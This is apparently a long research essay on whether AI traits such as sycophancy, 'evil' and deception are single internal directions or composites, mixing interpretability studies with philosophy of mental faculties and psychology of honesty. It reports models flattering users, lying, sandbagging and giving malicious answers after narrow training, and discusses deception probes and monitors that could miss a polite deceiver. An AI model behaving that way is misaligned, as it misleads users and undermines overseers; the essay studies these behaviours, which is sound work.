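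Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise at every layer of Qwen3-30B. The directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in early layers but only 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a cosine below 0.2 at every layer. The researchers conclude that the model represents three distinct behaviours.

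Two ordinary features could produce the same cosines. Let a be a direction for agreeing with the user and t a direction for giving a true answer. Write each activation as Aa + Tt, where A is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, and T is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. If all four combinations are equally common, the difference of means for sycophantic agreement is proportional to a − t, and the one for genuine agreement is proportional to a + t. If a and t are at right angles, the cosine between these two is

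(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²)/(‖a‖² + ‖t‖²).

At a cosine of 0.99, t would be about 7% as long as a, and at a cosine of 0.07, t would be about 93% as long as a. So the directions would separate in the middle layers simply because the model had computed which answer was true. On this account, sycophantic agreement is a composite of "agrees with the user" and "false". Ordinary and negated statements gave different truth directions for a similar reason: two features were combined with different signs.

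After removing the genuine-agreement directions, the researchers could still detect sycophantic agreement in later layers. This doesn't rule out the simpler account, because when a and t are equally long, a + t and a − t are at right angles, so removing one leaves the other intact.

The steering results have a related problem. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest change in the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point. But the unsteered model already agreed with nearly every true suggestion, so genuine agreement could barely rise. Similarly, when the researchers steered against genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement was already near zero and could barely fall.

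A harder set of questions avoids most of this problem, because the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. On these questions, the intended effect of steering was 4.5 times as large as the largest side effect for sycophantic agreement, and 2.9 times as large for genuine agreement. This is decent evidence that the two can vary separately, though they separate much less cleanly here.

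The separation of praise from agreement is more convincing, because a model can praise a user whether or not it agrees. Steering praise had little effect on agreement in the Qwen models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed praise by 38.8 points on average and another behaviour by 7.9. Vennemeyer and colleagues had no natural set of conversations for testing praise, so this result rests mainly on phrases they added to the examples.

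### The answer can depend on the model

A model can also give in to a user on a matter of fact or opinion. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the two in conversations where the user pushed back after the model had either corrected a false claim (the factual cases) or taken a neutral position (the opinion cases). The table shows how similar the steering vectors were and how well probes transferred.

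| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe, tested on opinions (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, tested on facts (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Every probe scored above 0.90 on its own kind of sycophancy. The steering results followed the same pattern. In Gemma, each steering vector worked about equally well on both kinds. In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by 19.

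"Sycophancy" may therefore refer to roughly one direction in one model and two in another. Baez and colleagues tried to match the datasets but acknowledge that the datasets may still differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy. Such differences could affect the two models differently. Still, the study shows why researchers need to check whether a decomposition found in one model holds in others.

Separate vectors also gave slightly better control of Llama. Among settings that didn't produce too many unusable answers, the lowest rate of factual sycophancy was 11% with a combined vector and 9% with two separate ones. For opinion sycophancy, the lowest rates were 14% and 7%. Some of this advantage may come from having two steering strengths to adjust, which gives more chances to find a low rate.

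### Building sycophancy from personality traits

These experiments divide sycophancy by what the model says. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, proposed dividing it by supposed motive. They started from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Each has four narrower facets. They suggested that one could build a sycophancy direction by adding and subtracting trait directions, for example

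v(sycophancy) ≈ v(agreeableness) − v(conscientiousness).

They also listed five combinations of facets. One was flexibility and liveliness with a lack of fairness, which they expected to produce strategic flattery.

The researchers had tested almost none of this. They measured only the cosine similarities between a sycophancy direction and the six broad traits, in four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. That fits the proposal poorly, because three of the five recipes take two of their three ingredients from those three traits, although a facet could still matter when the broad trait doesn't. The researchers also suggested that modesty might increase sycophancy, but one of their recipes subtracts modesty.

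A proper test would measure how much of the sycophancy direction a combination of the trait directions can reproduce. Suppose two trait directions are at right angles to each other and have cosines of 0.4 and 0.3 with sycophancy. Their best combination accounts for 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 of the sycophancy direction's squared length, which leaves three quarters unexplained. Even a perfect reconstruction would still need a causal test.

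Overlap between the traits makes the recipes harder to interpret. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding by Bhandari and colleagues that steering directions for the Big Five, another set of broad personality traits, depend on one another. If extraversion and agreeableness share a component, we can't tell which trait to attribute it to. The study therefore extracted a direction for each combination of traits, then measured how much of that direction the single-trait directions explained.

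Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) returned to the idea in *Gotta Catch them all*. They gave Gemma 2 9B three personas based on HEXACO facets: one that agrees out of warmth, one that seeks approval and one that avoids conflict. They tested each persona in 948 situations that put social pressure on the model. A language model that read the answers identified the correct persona for 57.8% of them, but probes separated the three personas perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

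Perfect separation means little here, because each persona came with its own system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), which a probe could detect. Jain and colleagues therefore also used situations designed to induce each mode without a persona, and probes separated these with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. They acknowledge that the texts of these situations also differed between modes. Transfer between the two settings is more informative, and it reached 81.7% accuracy at layer 22 after correction for a constant offset, compared with about 33% by chance.

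The modes also had a lot in common. Their strongest directions were nearly parallel, and they mostly relied on the same attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. Adding eight of a mode's directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the mode's effect for approval seeking but 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions changed little in any mode, so the model seems to hold the same information elsewhere.

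Jain and colleagues also claim that the model is conflict-avoidant by default, because the neutral activations were closest to the conflict-avoidant mode in 84.7% of comparisons. A simpler explanation is that the instruction to avoid conflict changed the model's activations least. They did not steer the model from one mode into another or build a mode by adding facet directions, so the original proposal is still largely untested.

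### How researchers derive "evil"

A trait vector is the difference between a model's average activations on answers that show a trait and on answers that don't. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated the method for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. A person supplies a trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes pairs of opposite instructions and questions that might bring out the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge scores the answers. The researchers keep the answers that follow their instructions, average the activations over each answer, and take the difference of means.

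The description used for evil mentioned harm, manipulation and suffering, motivated by malice and hatred. Someone can manipulate others without hating them, so the description combines several things, and the vector will too.

Chen and colleagues also compared the evil vector with the latents of an SAE. The most similar latents included some for insults, cruelty and hacking. This comparison is useful for finding related latents, but it doesn't establish that they are parts of the vector. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the vector accounts for only 4% of its squared length. To establish that evil is composite, researchers would need to show that these latents together reconstruct most of the vector, and that steering with each one changes a different part of the behaviour.

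Steering can also change a trait through vectors designed for something else. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for critical roles, which the researchers had not designed for sycophancy, reduced it in two models. A critic disagrees more often, so a vector that changes the role also changes how often the model agrees. The result therefore doesn't show that a direction for being a critic is part of sycophancy.

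Context can override a trait vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a model chose the five statements out of ten that best described its persona. Steering with the vector moved its choices smoothly from introverted to extraverted. When the prompt included a description of a character, the effect disappeared completely, and the choices followed the description. The vector influenced how the model filled in an unspecified personality but did not control a lasting trait.

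### Evidence that traits move together

Vectors with different names often have much the same effect, which is an argument for treating the traits as one. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits, including autonomy, tool use and deference to the user. Every vector, even the one for deference, mainly increased autonomy and reduced deference. The autonomy vector had a slightly larger effect on the measure of tool use (1.00 standard deviations) than on that of autonomy (0.94).

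The vectors still differed in the kind of action they encouraged. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. With the autonomy vector, 48% ran code and 44% searched the web. With the tool-use vector, 88% searched the web. As with refusal, there was a large shared effect and smaller differences in how the model carried it out. The shared effect could also mean that the researchers' examples of all five traits differed in how active the model was.

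The strongest evidence for unity comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. It then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The wider change did not appear when the training examples gave a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a class on security. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would write it secretly.

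In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to look for this character. They compared latents before and after narrow training and found a small group that had become more active. The most important, which they named "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering against it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Several other latents in the group were related to sarcasm or satire.

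In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a direction from one misaligned model to reduce misalignment in others that had received different harmful training. But they also found signs of specialisation in a model trained on bad medical advice through nine very simple changes to its weights. Six of the changes contributed to general misalignment, while two mainly affected medical answers.

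These experiments show that one change can move many behaviours together, but not that "evil" is elementary. Text about villains contains threats, lies and insults in the same passages, so a network may learn a persona latent that promotes all of them. Under the criterion of separate variation, such behaviours look like a single unit if we consider only this kind of training, but like several if other training or steering can change one without changing the rest. Vennemeyer and colleagues found such separation for praise and agreement, though in different models and for milder behaviours.

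This kind of unity can still matter for safety. A monitor for the toxic persona might catch many kinds of misconduct that appear after narrow training, even if the persona has parts. However, it could miss a model that deceives users but is otherwise polite and helpful.

### Why an SAE can misread a trait vector

Feeding a trait vector to an SAE to see which latents become active can mislead us about the vector's parts, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explained in *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, but a trait vector is the difference between two average activations. Subtraction removes most of what the two averages share, which usually leaves a much shorter vector than any the SAE was trained on. Latents also can't have negative values, so the SAE can't directly represent that a trait reduces a feature.

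A small example shows both problems. Suppose an SAE has two latents, with activities

f1 = ReLU(x1 − 1) and f2 = ReLU(x2 − 1),

where x1 and x2 are the two entries of an activation. Let the activation be (6, 1) for evil answers and (4, 3) for ordinary ones. The latents are then (5, 0) for evil answers and (3, 2) for ordinary ones. Evil therefore raises the first latent by 2 and lowers the second by 2. If the second latent represents concern for others, its fall is half of the story.

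The trait vector is (6, 1) − (4, 3) = (2, −2). Feeding it to the SAE gives (1, 0). The first latent's increase is too small because the encoder subtracts a threshold, which should not be applied to a difference. The second latent's decrease is missing. Making the vector ten times longer gives (19, 0), so the error in the first latent is smaller relative to the vector's size, but the second latent's decrease is still missing. A researcher who relied on this output would conclude that evil consists of the first feature alone.

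One remedy is to encode the examples before subtracting. The order matters because ReLU isn't linear. In the toy case, (5, 0) − (3, 2) gives the correct answer, (2, −2). Wang and colleagues encoded examples first and compared average latent activity before and after training. Joad and colleagues also encoded first, but compared how often latents were active on the two groups of prompts. They then used the refusal latents active on each prompt to rebuild the corresponding refusal direction. The average cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original directions was 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the category. Encoding the examples first is much better than encoding a direction, but Joad and colleagues kept only latents that were more active for refusals, so their analysis would still miss anything that refusal suppresses.

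Another remedy is to skip the encoder and write the trait vector as a sum of a few decoder directions, allowing negative coefficients. In the toy case this gives the correct answer, 2d1 − 2d2. But with a large dictionary of overlapping directions, many sums may fit the vector almost equally well. A third approach, used in the study of autonomy and tool use, is to train a probe on the latents and use the decoder to turn the probe's weights back into a direction. The probe's weights can be negative, but as with any probe, some may belong to features unrelated to the trait.

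All three remedies are also limited by splitting and absorption in the SAE. If the dictionary has a latent for cruel insults but none for cruelty by itself, no method of breaking a trait vector into that dictionary's latents can find cruelty as a separate part.

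## Does naming a faculty explain behaviour or only restate it?

Researchers compute a trait vector for "evil" from answers that a judge has already scored as evil. If they then say that a model gave a cruel answer because its evil vector was active, they may only be restating that the answer was cruel. Critics have made this complaint about explanations of human behaviour since at least the seventeenth century. It is often right, but it doesn't apply to every explanation that names a trait.

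### Opium, digestion and memory

The best-known example of an explanation that only restates the behaviour is a joke in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a dormitive virtue (a power to cause sleep), and they applaud and admit him to the profession. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects more serious examples from the same period. Glanvill called the claim that fire burns because of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". Malebranche complained that philosophers gave fire a separate faculty for each thing it does, such as drying, hardening and softening. A researcher with a dictionary of a million latents could easily do the same by finding a label for every kind of answer a model gives.

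Locke argued in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), that naming a faculty of the mind only restates what the mind does. People said that the digestive faculty digests food and that the will chooses. Locke thought this amounted to saying that "the ability to digest, digested", and that we might as well invent a singing faculty that sings and a dancing faculty that dances.

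Locke accepted that people have faculties, since they can only do what they are able to do. He objected to treating a faculty as a separate agent inside the person that can command or obey other faculties. When singing a tune prompts somebody to dance, one event causes another, but the power to sing doesn't act on the power to dance. Saying that a model has a deception feature is a claim about a power, because it describes something the model can represent. Locke's objection doesn't apply to saying that the feature was active at a particular word, because that describes an event.

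By the early nineteenth century, German psychologists had arranged the faculties into a system, with memory, imagination and reason placed under larger faculties for representing, feeling and desiring. The philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart attacked this system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Friedrich Herbart* (2015), he argued that faculties are only class concepts. "Memory" just groups many separate acts of remembering under one name, so it can't explain them. He also objected that the theory couldn't account for how faculties affect one another. His most serious complaint was that it ignored particular cases and neglected exact description.

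Herbart wrote, in a passage quoted in Ribot's chapter *Herbart*, that assuming mental faculties turns psychology into a mythology. Psychologists had already divided memory into memory for places, for names and for things, and he asked whether the dividing would ever end. The splitting of latents in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raises a similar question, although an algorithm does the dividing.

Herbart wanted to replace faculties with a mathematics of ideas that inhibit one another. Suppose two completely opposed ideas have strengths 3 and 2. Together they lose 2, the strength of the weaker idea, and they share the loss in inverse proportion to their strengths. The stronger idea falls by 4/5 to 11/5, and the weaker falls by 6/5 to 4/5. The arithmetic is exact, but Herbart couldn't measure the strength of an idea, and nobody has built much on his equations. Researchers can measure a network's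 activations precisely, but a precise score on a direction labelled "deception" doesn't show that the direction has anything to do with deception.

### Where the circle lies

We can write the objection to the dormitive virtue as an argument:

1. Opium reliably makes people sleep, and we want to know why.
2. The proposed answer is that opium has a dormitive virtue.
3. A dormitive virtue is nothing more than a reliable tendency to make people sleep.
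4. So the answer is that opium reliably makes people sleep because it reliably makes people sleep.
5. Nothing explains itself, so the answer explains nothing.

The circularity comes from step 3, which equates the virtue with the pattern we wanted to explain. A defender can reject that step and say that the virtue is a real property of opium that produces the pattern. Taylor describes the usual response, that the virtue then becomes mysterious because we know nothing about it except that it makes people sleep. The circularity is now in the evidence rather than in the meaning of the words, since the sleep is our only reason to believe in the virtue that is supposed to cause it.

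It is much less serious for an explanation to be supported only by the facts it explains than for it to merely restate them. In 1846, Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and at first those irregularities were his only evidence for it. But his hypothesis went beyond them because it included a position for the planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. An "irregularity virtue" in Uranus would have fitted the same data without giving astronomers anywhere to look.

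It also matters whether we are explaining a pattern or a single event. Taylor contrasts the candidate's answer with the sentence "Laura fell asleep because she ingested opium, which has a dormitive virtue". This is a better explanation, because taking opium and falling asleep are separate events, and Laura might have dozed off from boredom instead. "Models lie because they have deception features" resembles the candidate's answer, whereas "The model lied because its deception feature was active" is more like the sentence about Laura, so its form alone doesn't make it circular. It can still become circular if all we know about the feature is that it is active when models lie.

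### What a name can tell us

Lewis pointed out in *Causal Explanation* that even the candidate's answer contains some information. On his view, to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and that information can be very abstract or even negative. For example, if we ask why a CIA agent was present when a head of state dropped dead, "just coincidence" is informative because it rules out a plot.

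Lewis imagines opium merchants who know that their product does nothing, so whenever a patient takes some, they sneak in and administer a real sleeping drug. Saying that opium has a dormitive virtue rules this out, because it implies that something about the opium itself is part of the cause of the sleep. Lewis adds that explanatory information varies in value, and this piece is of very little use to a doctor.

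"It lied because its deception feature was active" can rule out some other explanations for a false answer. For example, the company's software might have replaced the model's answer, or the model might have picked a false word by chance. Language models usually pick each word at random according to the probabilities they have computed, so a model that gives the true answer a probability of 95% will still sometimes print a false one. If the sentence about the feature is correct, something in the model's own computation made the lie more likely, but that leaves open nearly everything about how the model came to lie.

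Historians and physicists often accept abstract explanations of this type. In *The metaphysics of dispositions and causes*, Handfield gives the example of a historian who explains why a country sought an unwise alliance by citing its neighbour's belligerent disposition. The explanation works because the disposition and the alliance belong to different countries. If the historian had cited the neighbour's belligerence to explain why the neighbour kept starting wars, we would want further explanation.

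Taylor argues that an explanation has to report something the event or pattern really depends on, and that the dependence has to be the kind the audience is asking about. Doctors usually want a mechanism because they want to intervene. An auditor deciding whether to release a model is in much the same position, so an explanation that would satisfy a philosopher may be of no use to her.

A name can also serve as a placeholder until somebody finds the mechanism. In the early nineteenth century, the chemist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine from opium. In 1973, three hundred years after Molière's play, several laboratories showed that the brain has receptors that bind opiates. Taylor quotes the philosopher McKitrick's explanation that morphine resembles peptides the body makes, binds to the same receptors and so causes sleep. The candidate in the play was right that opium has a property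 that makes people sleep.

But his answer misleadingly suggested that the rest of the explanation lay entirely in the drug. Part of it is in the patient, because morphine has no such effect on a body without the right receptors. Locke had written that powers are relations, and this one is a relation between a molecule and a brain. The effect of a direction in a network likewise depends on the later layers that read it, so studying the direction alone can't fully explain that effect.

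Using a faculty's name as a placeholder for an unknown mechanism also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the mechanism. Phrenologists matched each mental faculty to a bump on the skull, as the British magazine The Psychologist recounts, but they never found mechanisms for the faculties they had named and located.

### Dispositions, modules and simpler capacities

Gilbert Ryle thought that the search for an inner mechanism often rests on a misunderstanding of the word that names the faculty. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he compares two ways to explain why a glass broke. We can name the event that caused the break, such as a stone hitting the glass. We can also say that the glass was brittle, which means that it was the kind that breaks when something hits it, not that a second event occurred. Similarly, to say that a man boasted out of vanity is to say that he tends to take opportunities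 to win admiration and took one here, not that an inner pang of vanity made him boast.

On this reading, a trait word explains something about an act without naming a cause inside the person. It connects the act to others that we can expect, and it excludes rival accounts, such as that the man was boasting to win a bet. Many philosophers have replied that a brittle glass has a structure that makes it brittle, and that we can reasonably ask about that structure. Ryle can agree, as long as we don't take "brittle" to be the structure's name.

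Ryle's distinction between dispositions and events is useful for networks because researchers use words such as "deceptive" for both. "This is a deceptive model" describes what the model tends to do. "Its deception feature was active" describes something that happened at one layer and one word, so it is more like the stone that hits a glass than the glass's brittleness. Evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the other. A model could lie constantly without any single feature being active every time. The deception feature could also be active in a model that never lies, for example when it processes a novel about liars.

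Jerry Fodor defended faculties as real mechanisms in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that some parts of the mind, mainly those for perception and language, are modules. A module deals with one kind of input, works fast and automatically, and can't use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal after you measure them, apparently because the visual system can't use what you have learned.

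This answers Herbart's argument about class concepts, since a module isn't just a name for a group of similar acts. Calling vision modular is a claim about which information can influence it, and experiments can test that. But Fodor thought that forming beliefs and making decisions were not modular, because they could draw on anything a person knows. Lying seems to belong with these, because a good liar has to consider what the listener already believes, what the listener could check and what would sound plausible. Fodor's theory therefore makes faculties respectable again, but it gives us little reason to expect a module for honesty.

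In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins described a different way to explain a capacity, by analysing it into simpler ones. An assembly line, for example, divides the building of a complicated product into many small tasks, each of which a worker can do with little training. The tasks and their order explain the factory's capacity to build the product. Cummins thought that an analysis explains more when the smaller capacities are much simpler than the original one, differ from it in kind, and are organised in a more complex way.

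These conditions rule out many analyses that sound informative. In his chapter *The Faculty Psychology And Associationism*, the psychologist G. F. Stout allows that conscience may be a compound of a power of judgement and a susceptibility to certain feelings, but says this in no way explains how a particular twinge of conscience arises. Dividing one faculty into two leaves us with two faculties to explain. Similarly, showing that a model's deception feature is a sum of "fabrication" and "concealment" would show that it is composite, but both components are still kinds of deception, and neither is obviously simpler than the original. Whether a feature is elementary is therefore a separate question from whether its name explains anything.

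### Honesty in schoolchildren

Psychologists have argued for almost a century about whether honesty in people is a single trait. The argument started with *Studies in Deceit* (1928), in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody could find out.

In one kind of test, the children sat an ordinary exam. The researchers secretly recorded their answers, then returned the papers with a key so the children could mark their own work. Any changed answer was evidence of cheating. In another, the children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and if they scored too well, they had probably peeked. In other tests, they took word tests home after promising not to get help, reported their own results in athletic contests, or worked on a puzzle that came in a box with a coin.

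Children were fairly consistent when the situation stayed nearly the same. A child who had copied from a key once was likely to do it again. But across different kinds of test, the average correlation was only about 0.23, so one test accounted for about 5% of the variation in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a set of habits, each tied to particular situations, rather than a unified trait.

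We can convert a correlation of 0.23 to AUROC, the measure researchers report for deception probes, if we suppose that half of the children cheat on one test and that scores on another follow a bell curve in each half. The AUROC is then about 0.63. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on role-play scored 0.606 on sandbagging. Although the first figure is based on comparing children and the second on comparing texts, in both cases knowing about one kind of deceit helps only a little in predicting another.

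Defenders of a general trait have a good reply. A single test is a noisy measure, because a child may be tired, or may not notice the chance to cheat. Adding up several tests cancels some of the noise. If k tests have an average correlation of r, the correlation between their total and the total of k similar tests should be about

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

With nine tests and r = 0.23, the reliability of the combined score is 2.07/2.84, or about 0.73. So a long series of temptations can rank children quite reliably, even though a child's behaviour in one is a weak predictor of their behaviour in the next.

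Roger Burton reanalysed Hartshorne and May's data in *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963). He kept only the more reliable tests and used principal components to look for a common factor. The first component accounted for roughly 35–43% of the variation. Burton concluded that children bring some general tendency to a tempting situation, though he agreed with Hartshorne and May that we can't sort people into the honest and the dishonest.

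The two conclusions differ mostly in what they call weak correlations. If six tests all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 5r)/6 of their variation. That is 17% when r is 0, 36% when r is 0.23, and 42% when r is 0.3. We would therefore expect weak correlations of the size that Hartshorne and May reported to produce a general factor of the size that Burton found.

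### Causes and summaries

A general factor may be a cause of the behaviour or only a summary of it. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden set out the difference in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). In a reflective model, a trait causes its indicators. Each test score is

x_i = λ_i·θ + e_i,

where θ is the child's honesty, λ_i is how strongly honesty affects test i, and e_i is everything else that affects it. In a formative model, the trait is a total that we compute from the indicators:

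S = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + ... + w_k·x_k.

Socioeconomic status is the standard example of the second kind. Researchers compute it from income, education and occupation. A person who gets a raise moves up in status, but it would be odd to say that her higher status caused the raise.

The two models predict different results when something changes. If honesty is a cause, anything that raises θ should improve a child's behaviour on every test. If it is a summary, we can raise the total by changing one indicator. Locking the coin in the box would stop a child from stealing it and so raise her total score, but she would be just as likely to copy from the answer key.

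Correlations alone can't show which model is right. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916, in a dispute about intelligence, that a general factor can appear without a general cause. Suppose children have 100 unrelated habits, and each test of honesty depends equally on 23 of them, drawn at random. Two tests will share about 5.3 habits on average, or 23% of the habits each depends on, so their average correlation will be 0.23. Hartshorne and May found about the same correlation, but the children in this example have no trait of honesty beyond the 100 habits.

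Borsboom and colleagues warn that a variable can account for differences between people without corresponding to anything inside one person. The MASK benchmark, for example, ranks language models by how often they lie under pressure. That ranking may predict how the models will do on other tests, but it doesn't follow that each model contains a component whose level determines its rank.

Modern personality research gives honesty a larger role than Hartshorne and May did. In Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee's HEXACO model, which researchers have also tried to find in language models, honesty-humility is one of six broad traits. It has four facets: sincerity (not flattering people to get something from them), fairness (not cheating or stealing), greed avoidance (little interest in wealth and status) and modesty (not feeling entitled to special treatment). The trait came from studies of which words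 people tend to use together when describing themselves. Only sincerity and fairness have much to do with honesty in the everyday sense. Someone who openly says he wants wealth and deserves special treatment would score low on the other two facets without lying.

Honesty-humility scores do predict behaviour. In 2018, Heck and colleagues reanalysed 16 studies in which about 5,000 participants could win money by misreporting something only they had seen, such as a die roll. People with higher scores were clearly less likely to cheat. Answering a questionnaire and reporting a die roll are different enough that this result is more than a restatement. But some of the questions ask about cheating and stealing, so part of the result may be that people who say they would cheat do cheat. If a single trait caused both the four facets and the cheating, the facet scores would not help predict who cheats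 once the trait's level was known. If the fairness score still helped, that would suggest that the broad trait is partly a summary of its facets.

### When a deception feature explains a lie

Suppose an auditor reads that a model lied because its deception feature was active. If researchers gave the feature that name because it was active during earlier lies, she can conclude that this lie resembled those lies inside the model. This classifies the lie but doesn't establish why the model told it, since the feature might only recognise lies after the model has told them. Four tests would show whether the feature's activity also explains the lie.

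The researchers should first be able to identify the feature's activity apart from the lie. A fixed direction with a fixed threshold partly meets this condition, since the score could be low even when the model lies. The score should also be high before the lie starts. In a language model that writes from left to right, the activation at one word can influence only later words, so a high score in the middle of a false sentence can't have caused its beginning and may only reflect that the text is now false. This timing requirement is demanding. In Luikham's experiments, a probe at the last token of the prompt barely predicted which temptations would lead to deception.

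Independent identification isn't enough by itself. Anyone could measure a phrenologist's bumps without knowing how the person behaved, and the bumps still explained nothing.

The feature should therefore also predict new behaviour, and the researchers should state the predictions in advance. More lies of the kind they used to find the feature are weak evidence, just as a child's copying from two answer keys tells us little about whether she would steal a coin. A feature named "deception" should be active when a model misleads somebody with true statements, and inactive when it makes an honest mistake or writes a story about a swindler. The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on simple facts generalised impressively in some cases, such as detecting concealed insider trading. But it also flagged fiction and role-play, so "deception" may be too narrow a name for what it detects.

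A prediction can succeed because the feature and the lie have a common cause. For example, a prompt that mentions a bribe might activate a latent for bribery and also lead the model to lie, without the latent contributing to the lie. Steering and ablation can test whether the feature contributes, most usefully by showing what the model would have said if the feature had been less active. Suppose a model lies in 60% of tempting cases. If researchers lower the feature's activation to its usual level in honest answers and the rate falls to 20%, many of the lies depended on something along that direction. The researchers also need to show that equally large changes along random directions leave the rate near 60%.

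Explaining a behaviour by a feature means claiming that the feature was active and that its activity caused the behaviour. This requires one direction that works for both detection and steering on the same occasion, but it is easy to combine evidence about two different directions by mistake. Luikham's best directions for steering came from the last prompt token, while the best ones for detection came from the answer.

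A feature can pass the test of intervention and still be composite. Lewis's example of a car crash includes a drunk driver, and he notes that drunkenness consists of many disabilities, several of which may have contributed in different ways. The driver still crashed because he was drunk. But someone designing a car that drunk people could drive safely would need to know which disabilities contributed to the crash, because slow reactions and poor judgement call for different remedies.

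The remaining test is therefore whether the behaviour can be analysed into simpler operations, in Cummins's sense. For a lie about a fact, one step might retrieve the true answer, another might represent what the user hopes to hear, and a later one might lower the probability of the true answer when the two conflict. None of these steps is itself an act of deception, and the first two also occur in honest replies. Such an explanation could also be shown to be wrong, because it implies that disabling the representation of the user's hopes should stop flattering lies but leave the model's knowledge intact.

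Research on refusal has made some progress towards an explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, and judging harm is a different kind of operation from refusing. For deception, the graphs of the secret-word experiment in Qwen3-4B at least show one latent's effect on another, but the two best-connected latents are labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information". If those labels are right, the graphs' explanation of how the model conceals a word relies partly on a smaller part of the model that conceals information.

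## Could deception belong to the whole system and to none of its parts?

If a lie consists of simpler operations, none of them has to be deceptive by itself, so a search for a deception feature could fail even in a model that deceives people constantly.

### Two vocabularies

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve something. This definition refers to beliefs and aims, whereas a description of a network's computation includes only activations, weights and the operations that connect them. Detecting deception from activations therefore requires translating them into beliefs and aims, and an intention may not correspond to any single variable in the network.

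An intention may sometimes correspond to a single direction in a network, as refusal seemed to when researchers found one for it. But an intention could also correspond to several simpler states. Strategic deception probably requires a model of the world, a model of the listener, some knowledge of one's own situation and a goal that lasts long enough to act on. A network could represent each of these without representing their combination. It could also have several mechanisms that do the same job, and use different ones depending on how a question is worded.

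In the hardest case, no particular part corresponds to the intention. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent could learn to expect them. But the program doesn't need a component for discovered attacks, because the search can find each one separately.

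If deception is like this, looking for the part that deceives is what Ryle called a category mistake. In his example, a visitor sees a university's colleges, libraries and laboratories, then asks where the university is. The university is the way these are organised, so there is no other building to show him.

The argument shows only that this could happen. Smith and colleagues don't find a chess-like search very plausible in a language model, but they use the example to show that behaviour can have a regular pattern without a shared internal cause. Some states may well have convenient counterparts in the network, but finding one for refusal is weak evidence that deception has one too, so researchers have to check each case.

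### The intentional stance

If a system deceives but none of its parts do, we need another way to explain what makes the system deceptive. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work suggests one. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can calculate from physics, or assume it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. We can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, he sometimes took this stance even towards a thermostat.

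Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that what we find this way is real, using the Game of Life as an example. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps, each depending on its own state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. A glider is a shape of five cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. No cell moves, but if we know that a glider is heading for a corner, we can predict the grid with far less work than calculating every cell. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the cells, and he thinks beliefs and desires are real patterns of this kind in behaviour.

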